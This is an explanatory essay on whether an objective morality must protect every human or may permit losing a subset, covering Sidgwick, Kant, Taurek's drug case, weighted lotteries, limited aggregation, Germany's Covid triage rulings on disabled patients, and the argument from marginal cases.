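# Whether objective ethics would require protecting the welfare of all humans or permit a subset

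## What the question asks and what "objective" adds

Objective ethics, which philosophers usually call moral realism, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what any person or society believes or wants. A moral realist thinks, for instance, that slavery was wrong even where nearly everyone approved of it. Ethical theories such as utilitarianism and Immanuel Kant's ethics are attempts to work out which moral claims are true.

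A moral principle is objective if it is true whatever anyone thinks of it. Objective principles might protect every human being. Or they might permit the loss of some people so long as others survive, or so long as a representative subset survives, meaning a part of humanity chosen to contain the kinds of people or lives found in the whole. Being objective doesn't determine what a principle requires, so an objective morality could leave some people out even though it doesn't belong to any one group.

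### What makes a moral claim objective

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives a standard illustration of objectivity. A diamond would be made of carbon even if everyone believed otherwise, but whether it is worth $1,000 depends on us, because it would be worth more if we all thought it was. Moral realists hold that the wrongness of cruelty, like the diamond's composition, does not depend on what we think about it. Dancy (2011) makes a similar point in *Moral realism*, that agreement among people no more makes an action right than it makes a bomb safe.

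Realists have several kinds of opponent. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments express something like approval or disapproval rather than aim at truth. Error theorists think that moral judgments aim at truth but never achieve it, much as atheists think of claims about God. Other anti-realists accept that there are moral facts but think they depend on human thought, as the price of a diamond does. Some philosophers also use "moral realism" for a weaker view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines a realist as anyone who thinks that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Some accounts add that these facts are independent of human thought. Objective ethics is this stronger view.

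In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, 62 per cent of the 1,719 who answered the question accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 26 per cent anti-realism. The poll covered philosophers who publish in English, and fewer than a quarter of those invited completed it. The question offered only the two labels, so some of the 62 per cent may hold the weaker view. Of the 1,024 who answered a more detailed question, about 32 per cent favoured a realism on which moral facts are natural facts, 27 per cent favoured one on which they are not, and 21 per cent favoured constructivism, on which moral truths come from a certain standpoint, such as that of fully rational agents. Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism counts as realism.

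Another result from the same poll matters more for whom morality protects. When asked which general theory of ethics they favoured, 37 per cent of respondents chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent chose deontology, which starts from duties, and 31 per cent chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. (Respondents could choose more than one.) Most of these philosophers think there are moral truths, but no theory about what those truths are has majority support.

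That combination is consistent, since realism "is not a particular substantive moral view", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. An objective egoist thinks it is true that everyone ought to do whatever best serves their own interests. An objective utilitarian thinks it is true that everyone ought to bring about the largest possible sum of welfare, where welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Someone else might think that each of us owes certain things to every other person, and that no sum of benefits to third parties removes those obligations. Each of the three can also claim that their principle would be true even if nobody believed it.

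People with much uglier views can also claim that those views are objectively true. The entry on anti-realism gives the example of someone who believes that people of different castes have different duties. If asked why, this person can give the full realist answer that this is just how the universe objectively is. The belief is surely false, but the problem is its content, so a critic has to argue about that content.

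### From reason to concern for everyone

Philosophers have tried to supply that argument. The two most influential attempts, one utilitarian and one Kantian, start only from what any reasonable person must accept.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick begins with a single life. He thinks it self-evident that a moment's coming later is in itself no reason to care about it less. A person's good on the whole combines the goods of all the moments in their life, and the goods of all individuals can be combined in the same way into a universal good. From "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", one individual's good matters no more than another's, unless more good is likely to come about in one case than in the other. Sidgwick adds a second principle, that a rational being ought to aim at good generally and not merely at some part of it. From these two principles he concludes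 that each of us must give anyone else's good as much regard as our own.

Sidgwick also saw that the argument needs the further premise that my happiness is good from the universe's point of view, and not just the thing for me to pursue. An egoist who accepts this premise has no grounds for ranking his own happiness above anyone else's equal happiness. But Sidgwick conceded that an egoist can escape the proof by claiming only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Sidgwick considered the distinction between one individual and another "real and fundamental", and could not see how to prove that it should not settle what each person ultimately aims at.

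In *Hedonism* (1903), a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore thought this concession absurd. He argued that if the egoist's happiness is good in itself, it is part of universal good, and everyone has an equal reason to pursue it. If it is not good in itself, the egoist has no reason to pursue it either. Moore thought that adding "for himself" to "good" changes nothing and can only confuse.

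If Moore were right, objective egoism would be incoherent and Sidgwick's gap would close, but the replies to Moore look good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of egoism, gives C. D. Broad's reply that an egoist can agree that equally pleasant states of mind are equally good no matter whose they are. The egoist denies that everyone ought to promote all of them, and holds that each person's proper concern is with his or her own. Deontologists also deny that one must always maximize the good, and nobody thinks they contradict themselves. None of this makes egoism attractive. In *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, Rachels (2002) calls it a wicked doctrine that is "wickedly hard to refute".

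A morality that favours a subset of humanity sits between egoism and Sidgwick's universal view. Someone who claims that only the welfare of blue-eyed people matters owes us a reason other than their eye colour. Sidgwick thought the points of view of one's family, country or species were arbitrary in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to see why the individual's point of view and the universe's should both escape this charge when everything in between fails. Sidgwick can fairly make the more modest claim that anyone who treats two people differently must be able to point to a difference in their natures or circumstances that justifies it. By his own account, this principle mostly shifts the burden of proof, and it does not tell us which differences justify unequal treatment.

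Even if the whole argument is granted, Sidgwick needs a separate argument to reach utilitarianism, one showing that universal good consists of happiness. Giving everyone's good equal weight also doesn't guarantee that everyone's welfare is protected, because the clause about more good being likely in one case than another allows one person's good to be sacrificed for someone else's.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant starts from the reasoning of the person who acts. His test is to act only on a maxim (the principle behind your action) that you can at the same time will as a universal law. One of his examples is a man who is doing well, sees others struggling, and resolves neither to rob them nor to help them. Kant admits that the human race could get along under such a law, but he argues that the man cannot will it, because he may one day need help himself and his own law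 would leave him no hope of getting it.

That gives a duty to help others and little else. In a note to the passage, the translator reviews the ethical duties in Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals* and finds that only this one has any connection with the universal-law test. The other fifteen rest on a different formula, which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes: treat humanity, in yourself and in everyone else, "never simply as a means, but always at the same time as an end". On the encyclopedia's reading, this requires at least that anyone your action affects be able to consent to it rationally. This protects people much more strongly than being counted in Sidgwick's sum does, because each person has the protection separately and a large enough gain to others does not automatically outweigh it.

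It too needs a further premise, as Kant admits. After stating his principle, he writes that "we are still not ready to prove" that any such imperative exists. His analysis of ordinary moral ideas shows what morality demands if there is such a thing as morality. To show that there is, he relies on the claim that rational beings are autonomous, meaning that they are free in the sense of making the law that binds them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, this seems to fall short for someone who wants proof that morality binds us. The argument also concerns rational beings, so whether it covers every human being, including newborn babies, depends on the basis of human equality.

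A principle can hold for everyone without being good for everyone, though Kant's test may suggest otherwise. R. M. Hare, the British philosopher who made "universalizability" a central term of twentieth-century ethics, recognized this. Someone who makes a universalizable judgment must make the same judgment in every relevantly similar case, with no exemptions for named individuals. This requirement restricts a principle's form but does not determine who benefits from it. Hare's own hard case was the fanatical Nazi who sincerely accepts that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish.

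Egoism also passes, since it gives the same instruction to everyone. One can see this by writing the principles out in the style of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains:

- For every person p and every act A, if A would make someone happy, then p has a reason to do A.
- For every person p and every act A, if A would make p happy, then p has a reason to do A.

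Both versions begin with "every person". The version with "someone" gives us all a common aim, and philosophers call its reasons agent-neutral. The version with the second p gives each of us a different aim, so its reasons are agent-relative. Replacing "someone" with "a member of the highest caste" produces a version that is just as universal in form, and even agent-neutral.

### What it would mean to protect everyone

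The word "protect" is also ambiguous. Suppose a town council is planning for floods, and a farmer lives alone at the river's mouth. Protecting the farmer might mean only counting the farmer's possible losses along with everyone else's, in which case the council could still build the wall around the town centre, where it saves the most, and leave the farm to flood. It might mean that the farmer has a claim to a warning and a place in a boat, which the council must meet regardless of how the losses add up. Or it might mean that the farmer is in fact alive and well the following spring.

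Sidgwick's argument, if it succeeds, shows that everyone's welfare counts. Kant's argument is meant to show that people have claims. Contractualism, the view that acts are right when allowed by principles that can be justified to each person, also supports such claims. No moral principle can guarantee that everyone ends up well, because a flood can still harm people when everyone has done all they ought to do. The serious disagreement is therefore about whether each human being has a claim, how strong it is, and whether enough benefit to others can defeat it.

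Philosophers separate axiology, a theory of which outcomes are better than others, from a theory of which acts are permitted. Three axiologies matter most for large losses of life. On the total view, the better outcome has the larger sum of welfare. On the average view, it has the higher welfare per person. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse, wholly or in one respect, only if it is better or worse for someone.

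These views can rank the same two worlds differently. Suppose one world has nine people, each with welfare of 10, and another has the same nine at the same level plus a tenth person at 2, whose life is modest but worth living. The larger world is better on the total view, because its total is 92 rather than 90, but worse on the average view, because its average is 9.2 rather than 10. On a person-affecting view, the larger world is not worse, since nobody is worse off in it. Whether it is better on that view depends on whether existing can be better for someone than never existing, which is a notoriously difficult question.

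A ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what anyone should do. The PhilPapers survey also covered two well-known cases. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can switch it to a side track where it will kill one; 63 per cent said to switch and 13 per cent said not to. In the other, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge; 22 per cent said to push him and 56 per cent said not to. Switching and pushing both result in one death instead of five, so philosophers who would switch but not push must think that what is permitted depends on more than the number of deaths. Usually the other factor is a constraint, a moral bar on treating someone in a certain way even when the outcome would be better. Someone who accepts constraints can agree that an outcome with fewer survivors would be better and still hold that nobody may bring it about.

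### Four ways to arrive at a subset

An ethical theory can leave some people unprotected by excluding them from the scope of moral concern, which is the set of beings whose welfare or claims count for their own sake. A club excludes its neighbours in this way if its members set the hours for loud music by considering only what members enjoy. Sidgwick asked whose happiness a utilitarian should count. He agreed with Bentham and Mill that it is the happiness of all beings capable of pleasure and pain, and he thought a narrower scope would be arbitrary. His scope includes every human who can feel pleasure or pain, along with many other creatures whose welfare may compete with ours.

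A person's welfare can be outweighed without being excluded from consideration. A city might demolish twelve houses to build a bypass that saves forty thousand commuters ten minutes a day. The twelve households can count for as much as anyone else and still lose, because the commuters' gains add up to more. This reasoning depends on aggregation, the practice of combining the benefits and losses of different people into one judgment. Someone who rejects aggregation, or accepts it only for losses of similar size, can say that no number of saved minutes adds up to a reason for taking a home.

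A dairy farmer sends an old cow to slaughter, raises a calf in its place, and considers the herd as good as before. The underlying claim, which philosophers call replaceability, is that the loss of one being can be made good by creating another whose life is at least as good. This sounds monstrous when applied to people, but it is hard to reject on the total view, where only the sum of welfare matters, regardless of whose it is. It is easier to reject on a person-affecting view, because the newcomer's good life does nothing for the one who died.

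Finally, a theory may hold that preserving a sample of humanity is enough, just as a library with six copies of a novel can discard five and still have the novel. Such a theory must locate what matters in kinds of people or kinds of lives, so that one member of a kind can stand in for the rest. It doesn't require that new people replace those lost or that anyone benefit from the loss. The usual axiologies differ on how bad this would be. A perfectly representative sample would have the same average welfare as all of humanity, so on the average view the world would be no worse with only the sample left, while on the total view nearly everything of value would be gone.

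## One life against five: when not everyone can be saved

The most common reason for leaving someone unprotected is scarcity. A lifeboat may have too few seats, or a hospital too few ventilators. The welfare of the people left behind still counts, but the welfare of a larger group may outweigh it.

Philosophers mostly debate this through one example, which Philippa Foot devised and John Taurek made famous. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek imagines owning a supply of a life-saving drug that six strangers will die without. One of them needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people think he should obviously save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin, even if the choice were between one person and fifty.

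### Why Taurek would toss a coin

Taurek starts with a variation in which he knows and likes David, the person who needs the whole supply of the drug. He thinks it would not be wrong to save David, and he expects many readers to agree. But if five deaths were so much worse than one that any impartial person had a duty to prevent them, liking David would seem far too weak a reason to cancel that duty. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers couldn't give it to a friend just because he preferred to. Taurek concludes that there was no duty to save the five in the first place.

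For readers who think it would be wrong to save David, Taurek changes the example so that the drug belongs to David. If we told David that five deaths would be far worse than his, he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Taurek thinks David may use the drug to save himself, and that if he may, someone else may also use it to save him.

The last step, from what a person may do for himself to what a bystander may do for him, is the weak one. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978) applies it to a choice between one stranger's life and another stranger's arm. If the second stranger may save his own arm, and we may do whatever he may do, then we may save his arm and let the first stranger die. Taurek accepted this. But most people think we may give our own arms special weight because they are ours, and a bystander doesn't have that reason.

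Taurek also argues, without relying on friendship or ownership, that losses to different people do not add up. If fifty people each have a mild headache, nobody has a migraine, and if five people die, none of them loses more than David would. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, Taurek would save five from one room before one from another, because the five together are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and each of the six people stands to lose the same. He therefore wants to give each an equal chance of survival.

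Taurek is right that nobody suffers five deaths, but it doesn't follow that five deaths are no worse than one. People can favor saving the five because each death would be terrible and there would be five of them, without imagining a single victim who suffers all the losses.

### Adding up and the separateness of persons

The most direct reply to Taurek is to add up the deaths: if each is equally bad, five are five times as bad as one. On the total view, five deaths are worse because the future welfare of five people normally adds up to more than that of one.

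The trouble with adding up lives is that the same method applies to smaller harms. Suppose a death is as bad as ten million mild headaches. Anyone who simply adds must then let a person die to spare ten million and one people a headache. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, complained that this kind of reasoning fails to take seriously the separateness of persons. A woman who has a tooth out to avoid months of toothache gets both the pain and the benefit, but a person who dies so that millions can avoid headaches gets nothing to make up for the loss.

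Critics of aggregation have therefore proposed comparing people's claims one against one. Thomas Nagel defended this idea, as did T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, who thinks that only the reasons of single individuals can count for or against a moral principle. On this method, the dying person has a stronger claim than each headache sufferer, however many there are. But in the drug case, the same method seems to lead back to Taurek's conclusion, because every comparison is between one life and another. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, considers this one of the most vexing problems for non-consequentialist moral theories.

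### Breaking the tie

Scanlon and the deontologist Frances Kamm tried to justify saving the larger number without adding people's claims together. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, presents their argument with three people. If only Alan needs the medicine, we must give it to him. If Bob needs it too and we can save only one of them, their claims balance and we may save either. Christine then joins them, and she can share the medicine with Bob, while Alan needs all of it. If we may still save Alan, we are choosing exactly as we would if Christine weren't there, and she could complain that her life isn't getting the same significance as the others'. So her claim must at least break the tie. In Taurek's case, one of the five balances the person who needs the whole supply, and the other four break the tie.

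Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that the argument reintroduces aggregation. Bob's and Christine's claims each only equal Alan's. Christine's decides the case only when combined with Bob's, so the argument relies on what the two can claim as a group. Brooks (2002) sets out the objection in *Saving the Greatest Number* and thinks Otsuka is right about this case, which seems correct. Even if each complaint belongs to a single person, as Scanlon can still insist, Alan can also complain about losing his life, and the two sides differ only in how many people are complaining.

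Doggett attacks an earlier step, arguing that even if we may save either side, Christine's presence makes a difference, because anyone who saves Bob must now save her too. On Scanlon's own view, a fourth person who joined Bob and Christine would make no more difference than that, since we already had to save their side.

Kamm also has an argument that never puts two people's claims together, which Brooks summarizes:

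1. It is equally bad if Alan alone dies or if Bob alone dies.
2. It is worse if Bob and Christine die than if Bob alone dies.
3. So it is worse if Bob and Christine die than if Alan alone dies.

Taurek's question is easy to answer at the second step, since the outcome is worse for Christine and better for nobody. He would have to reject the first step, because he refuses to compare the deaths of strangers from no particular person's point of view. Most people will find that step harder to give up than Taurek did. But the conclusion is only about which outcome is worse, so someone who thinks that what we ought to do can differ from what would be best needs a further reason to save Bob and Christine.

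### What chance each person gets

We could also answer Christine's complaint by giving her side better odds. In Jens Timmermann's lottery, which *A New Taurek Problem* applies to the drug case, each of the six people has a one-in-six chance of being picked. If one of the five is picked, the other four live too, because there is enough of the drug for all of them. So each of the five has a 5/6 chance of living, and the person who needs the whole supply has a 1/6 chance.

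| Rule | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Lottery weighted by group size | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 4.3 |

The expected number of lives saved is the average number of survivors if we faced the same choice many times. The coin flip saves five people half the time and one person half the time, for an average of 3. The weighted lottery saves an average of (5/6 × 5) + (1/6 × 1) = 26/6, or about 4.3.

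Giving the one an even chance therefore saves two fewer lives on average than simply saving the five, while a one-in-six chance saves two-thirds of a life fewer. The difference between the two lotteries grows with the size of the larger group. With fifty people against one, the coin saves an average of 25.5 and the weighted lottery about 49. However large the bigger group is, the weighted lottery's average is always less than one life short of what simply saving the many would achieve.

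That makes the lottery look like a way of being fair to the minority with little loss, but philosophers disagree about whether it is fair. Scanlon thinks that once everyone's claim has had its full weight, there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007) adds that we should distribute the good of being saved, not the chance of it. Someone who loses the lottery dies, just like someone who was never entered in it. Saunders, in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, replies that such objections do not refute the lottery's fairness. Adams, in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, argues that the most plausible version of the lottery fails to treat each person with equal respect.

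People's chances of survival are different if we choose before anyone knows which group they will be in. In *Save the Five*, a die roll has already determined which one of six people will go to a small island while the other five go to a bigger one, but nobody has seen the result. Sending the only rescue ship to the bigger island gives each of the six a 5/6 chance of survival. A coin toss would give each of them 1/2, and the weighted lottery 13/18, or about 0.72. Saving the five therefore gives everyone the best chance of the three rules, including the person who will turn out to be alone.

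The paper then argues for saving the five by considering people one at a time. Suppose Alex is in danger, and we can arrange either that he lives only if the die came up 1, or that he lives only if it did not. Obviously we should choose the second. If we make the same choice separately for each of the six, matching each person to a different number, we end up choosing to save the five. We never have to add one person's loss to another's. The argument relies on little more than the premise that we should improve someone's chance of survival when this affects nobody else.

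Taurek could accept this but say that his own case is different, because the person who needs the whole supply already has no chance under a rule of saving the most people. He argued similarly about a coastguard captain who must choose between a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people in the south. If everyone who shares the ship agreed in advance to save as many as possible, without knowing where they would be, the captain must go north. But islanders who already live in the south would have no such reason to agree. *Save the Five* argues that this reply doesn't defend Taurek's view about strangers. Still, the argument is clearly strongest for services like public ambulances, whose users mostly can't predict whether they will be in the larger or smaller group.

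### Limited aggregation

People who compare claims one against one and never add them together also face a problem. Otsuka's *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* describes four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer with three pills. One pill would restore both arms to any of the first three people, and more pills would not help them further. The fourth person would regain one limb for each pill.

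Suppose the rescuer plans to give all three pills to the fourth person. Moving one pill to someone else would mean one fewer limb for the fourth person but two more for someone who would otherwise be worse off, so the one-against-one method favours moving it. The same goes for the second pill and the third. Three people then get two limbs back each, and the fourth gets none. But the fourth person has lost the chance to regain three limbs, and each of the others would lose only two, so the method favours giving all the pills back. The rescuer could repeat this cycle forever. Someone who adds up the benefits to different people would stop at six restored limbs. Taurek may avoid this problem, since he doesn't think that we must always meet the stronger of two claims, but that leaves him with his view about the arm and the life.

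Limited aggregation adds up different people's claims in some cases but not in others. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) imagines a health manager who can save one young adult from fatal appendicitis or spend the same money on something else. Voorhoeve thinks that preventing enough cases of paraplegia would matter more than saving the one life, but that preventing any number of mild, day-long headaches would not.

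Under his principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more the person would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. We should then add up the relevant claims, weighted by strength, and satisfy the largest sum. In Taurek's case all six claims are equally strong and therefore relevant, so the principle favors saving the five.

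Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what each person could decently put ahead of a stranger's life. Accepting paraplegia to save a stranger would be admirable, but it isn't a duty. Letting a stranger die to avoid a headache would be wrong. So even if all the headache sufferers were as selfish as morality allows, each would have to agree, comparing their own headache with the stranger's death, that the stranger comes first. This makes good use of the partiality that Taurek started from and gives a reason for drawing the line between headaches and paraplegia. Kamm draws the line elsewhere and, as Voorhoeve reports in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, has argued that even 10,000 cases of paraplegia can't outweigh one death, a view he finds absurd.

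Voorhoeve cites some evidence that his pair of judgments is common. In an online survey of 532 people, 64 per cent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a life but that headaches never could. 31 per cent thought that neither could, and 4 per cent thought that both could. The respondents were mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey doesn't show what the public thinks. He also points to the public outrage in Oregon after officials setting priorities for Medicaid in 1990 ranked capping teeth above treating fatal appendicitis because capping was more cost-effective.

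In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) thinks the biggest problem for limited aggregation is a dilemma devised by Joe Horton, which Hart explains with hospital wards. Suppose five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia, but no number of lost fingers can outweigh a death. A hospital should then save the five limbs rather than the dying man and, in a separate choice, save the thousand fingers rather than prevent the hundred cases of paraplegia. Now the administrators merge the wards, putting the dying man with the people facing paraplegia and the limb patients with the finger patients. The hospital can treat only one of the merged wards.

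It would be a serious mistake for the hospital to treat the limb and finger patients. The dying man alone would have taken priority over the thousand finger patients. His side has since gained a hundred people facing paraplegia, while the other side has gained only five people facing the loss of a limb. His side has gained more people, with stronger claims, yet it now loses. But if the hospital treats the dying man and the people facing paraplegia, two groups that lost separately win together only because the patients were regrouped.

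Hart accepts the second result. He compares it to picking a football team, where the side with the better player in every position can lose to one whose players combine well. Claims might interact in a similar way, but patients don't work together as teammates do, and it is odd that someone's treatment should depend on who shares the ward. Simply adding up the claims avoids this oddity, because two larger sums always make a larger total. But addition would also mean letting someone die to prevent a great many headaches, and it is reasonable to think that this is worse than the oddity. Philosophers are still working on the view Hart defends, and Mann (2026) defends it in a doctoral thesis.

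### What equal concern can mean

No rule could save all six people, so if an objective morality requires equal concern for everyone, that concern can't mean saving everyone. Taurek thinks it means giving each person an equal chance of being saved, while Scanlon thinks it means giving each person's claim its full weight. They therefore disagree about what the one who dies could reasonably have asked for.

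Neither thinks that this person's life was worth less. Tomlin notes in *On Limited Aggregation* (2017) that a duty to save the five doesn't settle whether we may kill the one to save them. Because the six differ only in how much of the drug they need, the case also leaves open whether a doctor may choose between patients on the basis of disability.

The loss is permissible only because there isn't enough of the drug to save everyone. If its owner found enough for a sixth person, it would be wrong to stop at five. Even the sceptic about numbers whom Otsuka describes agrees that we must save an extra person when nobody else would be worse off.

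## Hospital triage and disabled patients: who is included in "all humans"

In June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, nine disabled people filed a complaint with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. They feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care beds ran short. Germany had no federal guidance on such decisions, which doctors call triage. The complainants argued that this put them at risk of discrimination (Human Rights Watch, 2022).

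Doctors widely relied on recommendations from DIVI, an association for intensive care and emergency medicine. These gave priority to the patients most likely to survive, and treated frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of a poor chance of survival. The complainants worried that doctors would see their disabilities the same way. Someone who needs help washing and eating can easily look frail to a doctor in a hurry.

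### What the court decided

In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (16 December 2021), the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had violated the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. The constitution forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The court read this as also requiring parliament to protect disabled people from discrimination by others, at least where their lives are at stake and they cannot protect themselves. Eight of the nine complainants succeeded. Parliament could choose the means, such as criteria in law, a rule that several people must decide together, or better training for staff.

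The court also said that doctors may consider a patient's chance of surviving the acute illness, because this "does not rely on appraising the worth of a human life". They may not consider how long the patient would live afterwards, because people whose disabilities shorten their lives, or whose doctors assume they do, would then regularly come last for treatment.

Suppose a hospital has one free bed and two patients who will die without it. Anna has a muscle disease. With the bed, she has a 60 per cent chance of surviving her infection and would then live about ten more years. Ben has no disability, a 50 per cent chance of surviving with the bed, and forty more years if he does. On the court's criterion, Anna gets the bed. Someone who counted expected years of life would give it to Ben, because he would gain twenty years on average (half of forty) and Anna would gain six (60 per cent of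 ten).

On the total view, Ben's extra years make saving him the better outcome, provided they are good years. A utilitarian can choose Ben while giving Anna's welfare equal weight, because he has more to lose. A utilitarian could still support the court's criterion as a rule for hospitals. Several experts told the court that medical staff often misjudge how good disabled people's lives are, and a rule that ignores life expectancy gives those mistakes less influence.

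The criterion doesn't give everyone an equal chance. If Anna's disease reduced her chance of surviving the infection to 40 per cent, Ben would get the bed, and the court accepts that. Over many such choices, its criterion saves the most lives, though not necessarily the most years of life. The court is therefore much closer to those who would save the greater number than to Taurek, who would toss a coin.

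The court said that human dignity prohibits weighing "life against life", but that parliament may still set criteria for distributing treatment. These positions are easier to reconcile if dignity concerns the reason a patient is denied treatment, since some patients will die under any criterion. A doctor can tell Ben's family that the bed was more likely to save Anna without suggesting that her life was worth more than his.

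### The law that followed

In December 2022 the German parliament added section 5c to the Infection Protection Act, the federal law on infectious diseases. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025), when an infectious disease contributed to a shortage, the section allowed doctors to consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree.

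Doctors also could not take a bed from one patient to give it to another with a better chance of survival, which is called ex-post triage. Suppose Ben is already on a ventilator with a 10 per cent chance of survival when Anna arrives with a 60 per cent chance. Moving the ventilator to Anna would save more lives on average, but the law forbade it. The ban could protect disabled patients who already had a bed, but others who arrived later could die as a result.

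Fourteen doctors, together with the Marburger Bund, a doctors' union, challenged the law as an unacceptable restriction on their freedom to practise medicine, according to the Deutscher Behindertenrat's *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts (BVerfG)*, a position paper from Germany's council of disability organisations. The court decided in their favour on 23 September 2025 and published the decision on 4 November. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the official notice of the ruling, lists all of section 5c as void because it is incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which guarantees occupational freedom.

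The court struck the law down mainly because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it. Occupational freedom includes a doctor's freedom to choose a treatment, and only a law passed by a parliament with the power to do so can restrict it. The court held that this power belonged to the sixteen German states. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Library of Congress notes that the court did not decide whether the survival criterion or the ban on ex-post triage was acceptable in substance. The doctors had also appealed to freedom of conscience, but the court rejected this argument because they had not pointed to specific treatment decisions.

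Ärztekammer Bremen welcomed the ruling on behalf of Bremen's doctors in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). But the duty from 2021 still stands, and the states now have to meet it. Berlin's government accepted this in December 2025 when it answered *Triage-Regelungen des Infektionsschutzgesetzes für verfassungswidrig erklärt* (2025), a written question from Wahlen, a Green member of the city's parliament. It said that all sixteen states should have the same rules and were discussing how to agree on them. In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat was still calling for those rules.

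The council wants to go further than the court did. It thinks that if several patients all have a real chance of surviving with intensive care, doctors should not rank them by how large that chance is. Anna's 60 per cent and Ben's 50 per cent would then count as equal. So would 80 per cent and 20 per cent, though ignoring that larger difference would lose more lives on average. Choosing between those two patients at random saves an average of 0.5 lives, while always choosing the first saves 0.8. The council doesn't say how doctors should choose instead.

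### The argument from marginal cases

The judges could start from a constitution that already protects disabled people, but an objective principle would have to be true even in a country whose constitution left them out. So a moral realist needs another reason to hold that every human counts equally.

The eight successful complainants had physical impairments, and their case didn't depend on anyone's mental abilities. Philosophers have found it much harder to explain the equality of infants and of people with the most severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, discusses people who have lacked self-consciousness from birth and hardly respond to their surroundings or to other people. Very few people with cognitive disabilities fit this description, but a claim about all humans has to include those who do.

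A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, and full moral status is the high status we normally attribute to adult humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a commonsense view on which infants and cognitively impaired people also have full moral status, and most animals do not. People do not agree on whether human fetuses, humans incapable of consciousness, or great apes have it. The entry surveys the existing theories and suggests that none fully justifies the commonsense view.

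The argument from marginal cases explains why this is so difficult. (The name is unfortunate, but it is the usual one.) It goes as follows:

1. If every human has a higher moral status than every other animal, then there is a morally relevant feature that every human has and no other animal has.
2. The only features that could be relevant in this way are mental capacities.
3. No mental capacity belongs to every human and to no other animal.
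4. So it is not true that every human has a higher moral status than every other animal.

One could accept the conclusion and treat animals much better while keeping all humans equal, or one could decide that some humans matter less than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* calls the second response a kind of "philosophical blowback" from debates about animals and abortion, in which philosophers often appeal to intellectual abilities without having disabled people in mind.

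The main proposals for the basis of equality include different groups:

| Proposed basis | Infants | People with the most severe cognitive disabilities | Other animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being able to reason | No | No | Few, if any |
| Having or developing a sense of justice | Nearly all | No | None that we know of |
| Sentience | Yes | Yes, if conscious | Many |
| Being human | Yes | Yes | None |
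| Relations to others | Usually | Usually | Some, such as pets |

Being human is the only basis that gives the results the commonsense view requires. But to show that it is the right basis, we also need to explain why it should matter.

### Reason and the range property

Kant argued that we owe respect to rational beings. This covers most adults, but a newborn baby can't reason about principles, and some people never will. Rationality also comes in degrees, so if it is what makes people matter, it isn't obvious why a brilliant logician shouldn't matter more than other people.

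John Rawls tried to solve the problem of degrees in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He observed that all the points inside a circle are equally inside it, even though some are nearer the centre, and he called being inside the circle a range property. For Rawls, the relevant range property is moral personality, the capacity to have a conception of one's own good and a sense of justice. Anyone who has this capacity to a minimum degree is entitled to equal justice, and having more of it makes no difference. The Deutscher Behindertenrat's triage proposal works the same way, but with a real chance of survival as the range property.

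Critics ask why the minimum should matter so much if the differences above it don't matter at all. A school can treat every mark over 50 as a pass, but it needs a reason to ignore the differences between those marks. The philosopher Ian Carter has suggested that respect is the reason, because once we know that someone is a moral agent, respecting them means not inspecting and grading their abilities any further. This is a good account of how citizens should treat each other, but it still depends on an initial judgment about who is a moral agent.

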